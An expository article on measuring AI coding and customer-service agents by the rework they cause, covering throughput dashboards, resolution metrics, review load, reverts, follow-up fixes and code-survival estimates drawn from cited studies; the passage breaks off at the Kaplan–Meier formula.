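# Measuring AI agents by the rework they cause, not the work they turn out

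## What agent dashboards count and what they leave out

Rework indicators measure how much of an AI agent's finished work people later have to correct, repeat or undo. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on real systems. Software teams use agents to write and change code, and customer-service departments use them to answer customers and make changes to their accounts. Managers usually judge these agents by throughput, the amount of work finished in a period. A dashboard counts a task as finished when a chosen event occurs, usually before anyone knows whether the task will need rework.

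### From a bug report to a merged pull request

Suppose a web shop prints the wrong date on invoices for customers abroad. A developer describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent then creates a branch, a separate version of the code to work in, and opens a draft pull request (PR), a proposed change that others can inspect. It pushes its edits to the branch as it works, then posts a "Copilot finished work" event and requests a review. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can run the project's automated tests, has at most 59 minutes per session, and opens exactly one PR per task.

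The developer reads the change and either sends it back with comments or merges it into the main code. The dashboard counts merges. GitHub treats merging as "a one-time event" and counts each pull request only on the day it is merged. GitHub's *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026) announced that administrators could also see the time from opening to merge. One of the company's dashboards labels merged pull requests per user per month "code shipped", although customers don't see a merged change until a later deployment releases it to the systems they use.

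GitHub's pull request fields cover creation, review, merging and timing, but not later changes that undo or repair a merge. A team's merge total can therefore rise when the work goes wrong. Suppose an agent's correction to an invoice date is merged, a developer undoes it through a second pull request, and the agent tries again in a third. The dashboard then shows three merges for one corrected date.

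### From a customer's message to a resolution

Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* lists the steps an agent takes when a customer wants an order sent to a new address: it opens the order system, verifies the customer's identity, makes the change and confirms that it worked. Vendors differ on what it means if the customer then stops replying.

The software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each resolution by its service agent, Fin. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves counts too, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution. A forum user observed in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that the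 deduction misses anyone who sends an email three days later instead.

Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* divides resolved sessions into confirmed and implied ones, and counts a session as resolved if it times out after reaching its closing step. Zendesk, which sells service-desk software, puts many such sessions in a separate "Undefined" state. The same exchange can therefore be counted as resolved on one dashboard and undefined on another.

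Many service desks also count closed tickets, where each ticket records one request. According to Zendesk's *About the ticket lifecycle and ticket statuses*, whoever handles a ticket sets it to Solved, and the system closes it some days later. The usual wait is four days without a response, according to Zendesk's *Ticket lifecycle*, though administrators can change it. A reply during the wait reopens the ticket. Zendesk explains elsewhere that a reply after the ticket closes creates a new follow-up ticket. If a customer replies on day six that an address is still wrong, the original ticket therefore stays closed and the follow-up becomes another ticket to close.

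Two more measures turn up on most service dashboards:

- The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a person, solved or not. The trigger is an absence: the conversation ends and no transfer has happened. Goerz (2026), in *How to Measure AI Agent Performance in the Contact Center*, calls this figure the deflection rate and keeps "containment" for conversations with no follow-up on the same issue, but she adds that many people in the trade use the two words interchangeably.
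- Handling time is the time spent on one contact, and the clock stops when the contact ends. Microsoft puts typical averages at 6 to 8 minutes in financial services and 12 to 18 in technical support. A second contact starts a new clock, which flatters quick failures. One 12-minute call that settles the matter gives an average of 12 minutes, while two 7-minute calls about the same problem give an average of 7 and take 14.

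Even if the definition of a resolved conversation stays the same, a resolution rate can change because someone redefined its denominator. In mid-2026 Intercom stopped counting conversations in which its AI agent, Fin, was active but never had the chance to answer. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher gives the example of a company with 250 resolved conversations, whose resolution rate rises from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500) under the new rule. There are decent reasons for the new denominator, but the 17-point increase doesn't reflect any additional work by Fin.

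### Rework and hidden rework

Rework is the labour of correcting, repeating or undoing work that somebody presented as finished. Hidden rework is the part that the measure used to judge the agent does not record. Whether rework is hidden therefore depends on the measure. For example, a revert, which undoes an earlier merged change, does not show up as rework in a count of merged pull requests but does in a count of reverts.

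Rework can appear at four points:

- Before acceptance. The reviewer finds that the invoice fix ignores daylight saving time and rewrites part of it, or the customer rejects the agent's answer and has to explain the problem again.
- After acceptance. A developer spots the fault in the merged code and reverts it or writes a follow-up fix. In the service case, a clerk finds the new address saved to the wrong order.
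- In production, meaning on the live systems. The change breaks the checkout page and engineers rush to withdraw it, a kind of event that the change failure rate tracks as a share of deployments.
- When the customer returns. The parcel went to the old address, and a person on the phone starts the whole case from the beginning.

Much of this labour stays hidden because someone other than the agent's user does it. Scientific American, drawing on researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that engineers can end up helping co-workers who have produced incomplete software through "vibe coding", which means prompting an AI for code and checking little of it. It also reported that low-quality AI submissions take up core developers' time in some open-source projects. A table of merged pull requests per person leaves out those hours. If the helpers merge less of their own work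 as a result, they look less productive in the table.

### Two agents and 100 tickets each

Say two service agents each receive 100 tickets in a month. Agent A closes all 100, and 30 come back. Agent B closes 80, of which 4 come back, and passes the other 20 to people.

The dashboard shows 100 tickets closed by A and 80 by B, but only 70 of A's stay closed, against 76 of B's. A would need fewer than 24 returns to beat B on tickets that stay closed. If the human staff take over returned tickets, they get 30 from A and 24 from B (the 20 it passed on plus the 4 returns). A's 30 also arrive later, from customers who have already had one failed answer. If the company instead sends the returned tickets back to A and A closes them again, a dashboard that counts closures will show 130 for A.

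The figures of 70 and 76 are still estimates of good work. Some customers reply to an old ticket with a new question, which isn't rework, and some give up after a bad answer and never come back.

### Easy and hard tickets

The comparison of A with B assumed that both received the same kind of tickets. Real agents and real people seldom do. Case mix is the blend of easy and hard tasks that an agent or a person receives, and it can reverse a comparison outright:

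| | Easy tickets | Returned | Hard tickets | Returned | Overall return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90 | 5% | 10 | 40% | 8.5% |
| People | 30 | 4% | 70 | 35% | 25.7% |

The agent has a higher return rate than people on both easy and hard tickets, yet its overall rate is about a third of theirs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the agent handled mostly easy tickets and the people handled mostly hard ones, so the overall rates largely reflect how hard the tickets were.

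The usual fix is to apply both sets of rates to the same mix of tickets. The 200 tickets in the table are 60% easy and 40% hard. On that mix, 19% of the agent's tickets would come back (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%), compared with 16.4% of the people's, which correctly puts the people ahead. This works only if someone sorts the tickets by difficulty before anyone handles them. If staff label a ticket "hard" because it came back, the label depends on the outcome being compared.

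Companies often deliberately give agents easier work than people, which is sensible. GitHub suggests assigning its agent "straightforward issues" so that developers can spend their time on more complex work. Intercom customers can set rules that send particular topics straight to a person. Under these arrangements, one would expect even a mediocre agent to have a low return rate.

A similar problem affects comparisons between people. GitHub's "adoption multiplier" compares developers who use its Copilot tools more deeply with "passive" users on merged pull requests per month and time to merge. The published definition doesn't adjust for the kind of work each group does. A developer with a backlog of small, routine fixes may well use an agent the most and also merge the most pull requests.

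### More code, fewer extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the largest field evidence on how far coding activity outpaces delivered software. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers. The tools it studies fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and submit a pull request.

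The researchers used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had not, and used the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier because a present-day comparison group might include people using AI without the researchers' knowledge. They then tracked each pair's weekly output relative to its level before the adoption date. Developers might simply adopt tools when a busy spell begins, so the researchers ran the same test on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting effect on commits (saved bundles of code changes), while Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed an effect of about 23%.

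With all three generations of AI tools, commits rose by about 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that a project publishes, rose by 30%. The commit and release figures aren't quite comparable, because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which the 30% leaves out since they cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by roughly 140%, still far more than releases.

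The study doesn't show that the gap between new code and releases comes from having to redo most of the new code. A release bundles many commits, so a team that publishes every second Friday can put twice as much into each version without releasing more often. The measure of releases is also coarse. For each developer, it counts the projects with at least one release in a given week, so a project that publishes three times that week still adds one.

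Demirer and colleagues themselves blame human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort at that stage. If the incoming work grows by a factor $A$ and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to incoming work, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra incoming work can replace missing human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 and 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Tripling the incoming work then raises the stage's output by 53%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59%. A shortage of people to review, combine and publish the code is enough to produce the gap, even with no rework in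 the model.

That shows only that the gap could exist without rework. The researchers call their production function "highly stylized", and reviewers busy with repairs would slow releases just as reviewers with too much to read would. The researchers also did not measure code quality directly and had only app ratings and downloads to go on. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to roughly 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. That might reflect poor apps, or customers with no time to try more of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own GitHub figures, which show more public activity but do not establish how much additional usable software came of it.

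The 180% may itself include some rework, because a faulty commit and the commit that repairs it each count as coding activity.

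## Reviewing and correcting agents' code before it is accepted

Rework on code often begins before anyone merges it. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice date opens its pull request on Monday morning. A developer reads it for 25 minutes, notices that it ignores daylight saving time and leaves three comments. The agent pushes a new version. She reads the change again, finds that one of the new tests would pass whatever the code did, rewrites the test herself and approves the result. The review and corrections take her an hour and a quarter. The throughput dashboard shows one merged pull request, the same as if she had approved it after ten seconds.

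Some of that time went into ordinary review, which isn't rework. Developers reviewed each other's changes long before agents existed, both to catch defects and to make sure that more than one person knew the code. The rework is the time that went into the comments about daylight saving, the second reading and the rewritten test. Code-hosting sites log events but not how long people spend on them, so a team has to infer the time spent on corrections from the logged events.

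### Five measures of review

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Hours from the first human review to merging or closing | Waiting counts the same as reading |
| Review rounds | Times a reviewer sends a change back and receives a new version | Repairs that the reviewer makes without sending the change back |
| Comments | Human comments per pull request, or per line changed | A thank-you counts the same as a serious defect |
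| Load per reviewer | Pull requests reviewed in a month, divided by the people who reviewed any | Size and difficulty of the changes |
| Share merged without human review | Merged pull requests with no recorded human review, divided by all merged ones | Reading that leaves no record, and approval without reading |

All five depend on distinguishing people from bots. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), bots accounted for about 38% of the review records and about half of the comments. A bot can respond within seconds of a pull request opening. If a team counts that response as the first review, its measured wait for a reviewer drops to seconds, and the hours before a person looks at the change are counted as review time.

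It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. The developer who assigned the invoice bug to the agent may be the only person who reads the agent's change. She could count as an independent reviewer, since she didn't write the code, or as an author checking her own work, since she asked for it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on this choice alone. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

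Missing records are also a problem. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them. People took a recorded part in reviewing only about 16%, and the other reviewed pull requests had reviews only from agents. But a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without recording a review, so at most 61% went unread.

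### A company that set out to double its merged pull requests

Researchers rarely get internal records from before and after a company sets a public throughput target. A study by He and colleagues uses such records from a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. It shared its data but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

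The researchers measured how each developer's output changed from earlier months, then divided that by the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using the tools, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, her output has grown 1.5-fold and theirs 1.1-fold. The estimated effect of her adoption is the ratio of the two, about 1.36.

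Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and they call it staggered when people start at different times, as they did here. Written as a product, the researchers' preferred model is

$$y_{it} = a_i \, m_t \, e^{\,b D_{it}} \, (1 + C_{i,t-1})^{c} \, u_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$. The term $a_i$ absorbs lasting differences between developers, and $m_t$ absorbs anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or the target itself. $D_{it}$ equals one in months when the developer used an AI tool, and $b$ is the size of the jump that comes with using one. $C_{i,t-1}$ counts the AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before, and $c$ measures how strongly output rises with them. The last term, $u_{it}$, is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The researchers fitted the model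 in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%. Adding the gain associated with accumulated use, at its April 2026 level, brings the estimate to 0.38 on the log scale, or $e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$ times the earlier output. The company's raw count of monthly pull requests per active developer rose much more, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise.

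Much of the difference between 1.46 and 2.09 comes from a rise in early 2026 among both users and non-users of the logged AI tools. The month terms remove this rise, but some of it may be due to AI, for example through review bots or tools outside the usage logs. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold, and can't narrow it further.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. It depends on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues. Output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption, but an eager developer might have started using AI and changed other habits in the same month. Productive people also accumulate AI-written lines faster, so the measured gain from accumulated use partly reflects their productivity rather than the effect of AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people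 who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

None of this uncertainty touches the basic problem for reviewers, who had to deal with every pull request whatever had caused it. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, since the workforce grew too, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. Load per reviewer doubled, and the company's review practice changed:

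| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Human review more than doubled in volume even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. On these shares, the number that people reviewed rose from roughly 89 to 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but silently approved roughly twice as many as before, so reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give.

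The same records show how review time can mislead. The researchers measured the time from first commit to merge and tracked the threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, which would look on a dashboard as if the team were catching up. For pull requests that received a written human comment, however, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company was sending fewer changes through close review, which had not become faster.

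### Did quality hold?

One could argue that the missing reviews did no harm. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers' own revert shares did not rise after they adopted AI. The researchers also compared pull requests carrying the company's "created by AI" label with other work by the same author in the same month. The labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more review rounds. Their authors were also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the following week or two.

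He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm to quality. Their caution is justified. The revert share fell by about a fifth because total pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, but reverts per developer still grew 1.4-fold, and someone has to carry out each one. Someone also has to notice a fault before it can be reverted, and by 2026 humans were reading fewer changes.

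The AI label also introduces bias, because developers may have given the agents safer changes. Reverts and quick fixes are poor measures of outages, defects that take a long time to appear, and code that the next developer can't follow.

The growth in bug fixes is the hardest result to reconcile with the optimistic reading. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, faster than new features (2.1-fold) or pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. If developers were repairing new code, part of the increase in output was rework. The researchers' checks for gaming found that pull requests had become larger, not smaller, but this doesn't settle the question because a large, legitimate bug fix may still repair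 a recent mistake.

The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with many new repositories and no budget limit on tools. He and colleagues suggest treating their throughput gain as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### Little review can mean good code or unread code

An approval without comment looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read a clean change carefully or did not read it at all. This ambiguity affects every review measure, and studies that follow reviewers over time have not resolved it.

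*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

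Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, meaning that people stop looking carefully after enough harmless changes. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That seems too strong, because it is sensible to inspect less when past code has proved reliable, and better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

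The median wait before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues rather than more careful reading, because comments fell at the same time.

Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But they measured whether a review took place, while Yu and colleagues looked at what individual reviewers did, mostly in earlier months. More changes could be getting reviewed even as each review becomes less thorough.

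In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. When such reviewers record few problems, that is weak evidence that the code is clean.

Heavy review effort is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean bad code, a difficult task or a conscientious reviewer. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. The agent pull requests averaged 2.24 comments and the human ones 1.54, but the median was one comment in both groups. A few heavily discussed pull requests produced most of the gap.

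Pull requests from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, had more comments and more commits than comparable human ones, while those from OpenAI's Codex had fewer of both. The researchers suggest that Devin's changes may have needed more repairs, or that developers may have given Codex simpler tasks. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Like a count of merges, that comparison leaves out rejected work. In the wider dataset behind it, projects rejected 2,135 of 9,428 agent pull requests, or 23%. Any time reviewers spent on those changes did not lead to a merge, so a team that divides review hours by merged pull requests should include the hours spent on rejected ones.

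Broader evidence suggests that agents add to review work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms, supplied by the engineering-analytics company Jellyfish. After firms adopted agents, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviews contained more comments. This is the human bottleneck in Demirer and colleagues' model, but here some of the extra work is correction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more review rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

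These results seem to conflict with the flat number of rounds at the company in He and colleagues' study, but the comparisons differ. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption, while He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author, at a company where more and more changes were getting no close review.

A review measure needs a later check on the same changes. One check is whether pull requests approved without comment need more reverts or fixes in the following months than those with written comments. This comparison can mislead, because reviewers tend to approve easy changes without comment, and easy changes break less often. A fairer test would be to have a second person carefully review a random sample of the changes approved without comment. If that person keeps finding faults, the low comment count was a sign that reviewers were not reading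 the code.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. Their data show that human review comments per line have fallen in leading open-source AI projects, but wordier code would lower that figure even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. An oral examination would at least distinguish someone who understood a change from someone who only approved it.

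### Timing the work of checking AI output

Timed experiments show hours of labour more directly than review logs do. The best-known is a trial from early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

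Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers worked out from screen recordings that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Roughly, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

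The trial measured the time an author spent on a task both before and after another developer reviewed the code, so it captured corrections that a merge count would miss. It did not measure the reviewer's time, so if AI had shifted work from the author to the reviewer, the trial would have recorded the shift as a saving.

The 19% figure is out of date. It describes the tools of early 2025, used by people who knew their code unusually well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a larger METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to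 9% more.

METR considers even those figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some participants too.

Tasks had also become harder to time. Developers would start an agent and work on something unrelated while it ran, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. This makes correction time hard to measure, because developers now check the agent's work in short stretches between other jobs. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time may not have produced equally good work.

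METR has since tried to assess a whole company's progress. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as one written before 2025, which a rework indicator would need to test.

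A later METR assessment, summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It measures research progress, and a company could achieve it while its staff spent a great deal of time correcting agents' code.

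Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they measure what people believe about their time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and paid about 70% of them to take part. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

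The published results don't separate the hours spent correcting AI output. Respondents had to mentally subtract the time they spent on checking and repairs, and the 2025 trial suggests that people do this badly, since its developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Workers estimating their own speed also have no reason to count the time a colleague spent reviewing the result.

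## Reverts, follow-up fixes and the survival of merged code

Suppose the invoice fix passes review and merges on Monday. On Thursday a customer in Brazil complains that an invoice still carries the wrong date. A developer can undo the whole merge, open a second pull request that corrects the time-zone calculation, or rewrite the faulty lines in passing while working on something else. Each response leaves traces in the version history, the record of every commit that the version-control system Git keeps. Three rework indicators use those traces:

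| Indicator | How to calculate it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Merged pull requests that someone later undoes, divided by all merged ones | Commit messages, because Git's revert command writes a standard one |
| Follow-up-fix rate | Merged pull requests that a later pull request corrects, divided by all merged ones | Later pull requests that edit the same files, which someone then has to read |
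| Code survival | Share of merged lines that nobody has changed after a given number of days | Git's "blame" command, which names the last commit to touch each line |

Reverts, follow-up fixes and code survival all need an observation window, because problems in a pull request merged yesterday may not have surfaced yet. A 30-day revert rate should leave out anything merged in the last 30 days. Otherwise a team that has just doubled its output will look more reliable than it is.

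### Reverts

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 public GitHub repositories. Five commercial agents had opened 33,596 of them and people the other 4,027, all between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days:

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
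| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

Codex had 6.1% of its pull requests reverted, compared with 11.5% for people, so its odds of a revert (reverted pull requests divided by those that stayed) are about half as high. Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would easily explain.

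These rates depend heavily on how Kraishan detected reverts. For each merged pull request, a program picked the file with the most changes, listed the commits that touched it over the next 90 days, and flagged any whose message was worded like a revert. The published procedure does not check whether a flagged commit undid that pull request or someone else's work on the same file.

The method therefore overcounts in busy files. If 1 commit in 100 is a revert, a file that receives 30 commits in 90 days has a 26% chance of at least one revert in that time, and a file that receives 3 has a 3% chance, however good the original pull request was. Teams also revert working code, for instance when a launch is delayed. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that reverts are an imperfect sign of trouble because they can come from refactoring or redesign.

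The method also undercounts reverts because it misses those made after day 90, partial reverts that leave the most-changed file alone, and commits with messages such as "go back to old date logic". Kraishan acknowledges that it misses silent rewrites, in which a developer replaces the faulty code without calling it a revert. They are also one reason the slightly lower revert share at the company that He and colleagues studied is weak evidence of quality.

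The comparison with people is also weaker because many of the agents' pull requests came from different projects. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also contained agent pull requests, but those repositories supplied only 9,750 of the agents' total. The revert comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of Codex's came from other projects. Codex's revert rate may be low partly because of the projects that use it, or because developers give it easier tasks.

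A company can measure its own reverts more accurately with little effort. Git's revert command writes the identifier of the undone commit into the new commit's message, so a script can match each revert to the merge it undid. This removes most of the overcounting but still misses changes that developers undo by hand.

### Follow-up fixes and who makes them

Developers often repair a faulty change instead of withdrawing it. To count these repairs, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, started with merged agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub that Kraishan also used. For each one they looked for a later pull request that met four conditions:

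1. It merged in the same repository within 30 days.
2. The dataset classified it as a fix.
3. It edited at least one of the same files.
4. At least one shared file was more than boilerplate, such as a changelog that nearly every pull request touches.

A pull request that passes these filters is only a candidate fix, because one file can contain two unrelated bugs. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one. They agreed on 45 and used those to develop a language-model judge for the rest. In later spot checks, a person confirmed 54 of 60 pairs that the judge had classified as direct fixes.

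Of 4,505 agent merges with a full 30-day window, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a fix that was verified by reading the pair. A team that counts every later bug fix to a shared file would overstate its follow-up-fix rate about fivefold. The verified rate is itself a low estimate because it leaves out fixes made in other files, after 30 days or as part of pull requests with another purpose.

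To compare agents with people, the researchers used the same cutoff date for both groups. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges. Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds of merge, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

The 2.34% fix rate also casts doubt on Kraishan's revert figures. If developers revert 11.5% of human pull requests within 90 days but fix only 2.34% within 30, they undo merged work far more often than they repair it. The windows and samples differ, and some reverts aren't labelled "fix", which could explain the gap, but it seems likelier that many of the flagged reverts undid something other than the pull requests they were counted against.

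Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that problems before a merge tended to be followed by problems after it. Among agent merges in the same repository, and after adjusting for the number of files, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. A team could use commit counts to decide which merged changes to review again.

Agents opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own merges, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, seem to have found the opposite. They followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people, in 100 repositories, for at least six months. People made 83.2% of the later commits to the agents' files.

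The two studies counted different kinds of changes. Sawada and colleagues counted every later commit to a file, including new features and tidying. Bug fixes made up only 11.7% of the commits to agents' files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only corrections. An agent could make most of the corrections to its own work while people made most of the other changes.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used a single set of pull requests to compare several ways of counting who later changed agents' code. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' lines. Among follow-up pull requests within 30 days, agents opened 25.5% of those that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed the other agents' code. When an agent did the follow-up work, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code, but people did most of the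 follow-up work on every count. The data could not isolate verified fixes, so the paper could not fully reconcile the two earlier results.

Misattributed commits add some noise to these figures. Sawada and colleagues counted a commit as an agent's only if it came from an agent's account. Claude Code often commits through a developer's account and adds a line naming itself as co-author, so this rule misses those commits. When Rahman and colleagues counted commits with such lines as the agent's, the human share of changes to agents' code fell from 87.7% to 83.7%.

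A fix can take up people's time even when an agent writes it. Someone may have to notice the wrong date on the Brazilian invoice, describe it to the agent and review the second attempt. None of these studies measured that time.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Reverts and verified fixes are rare, so a small team may see only a handful in a quarter. Code survival is measured on every merged line, and it also includes rewrites that nobody labeled as reverts or fixes. A survival curve starts at 100% on the day of the merge and drops whenever someone changes or deletes a line. If the curve is at 81% on day 60, an estimated 81% of lines last at least 60 days without being changed or deleted.

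The estimate needs some care because recent lines haven't had 60 days yet. Say a team merges 100 lines, and developers change 10 of them by day 30. For 40 of the others the data end at day 30, because they merged only a month ago. Of the 50 still under observation, developers change 5 by day 60. Treating the 40 recent lines as survivors would give 85%, and throwing them out would give 75%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each line for as long as it was under observation:

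$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

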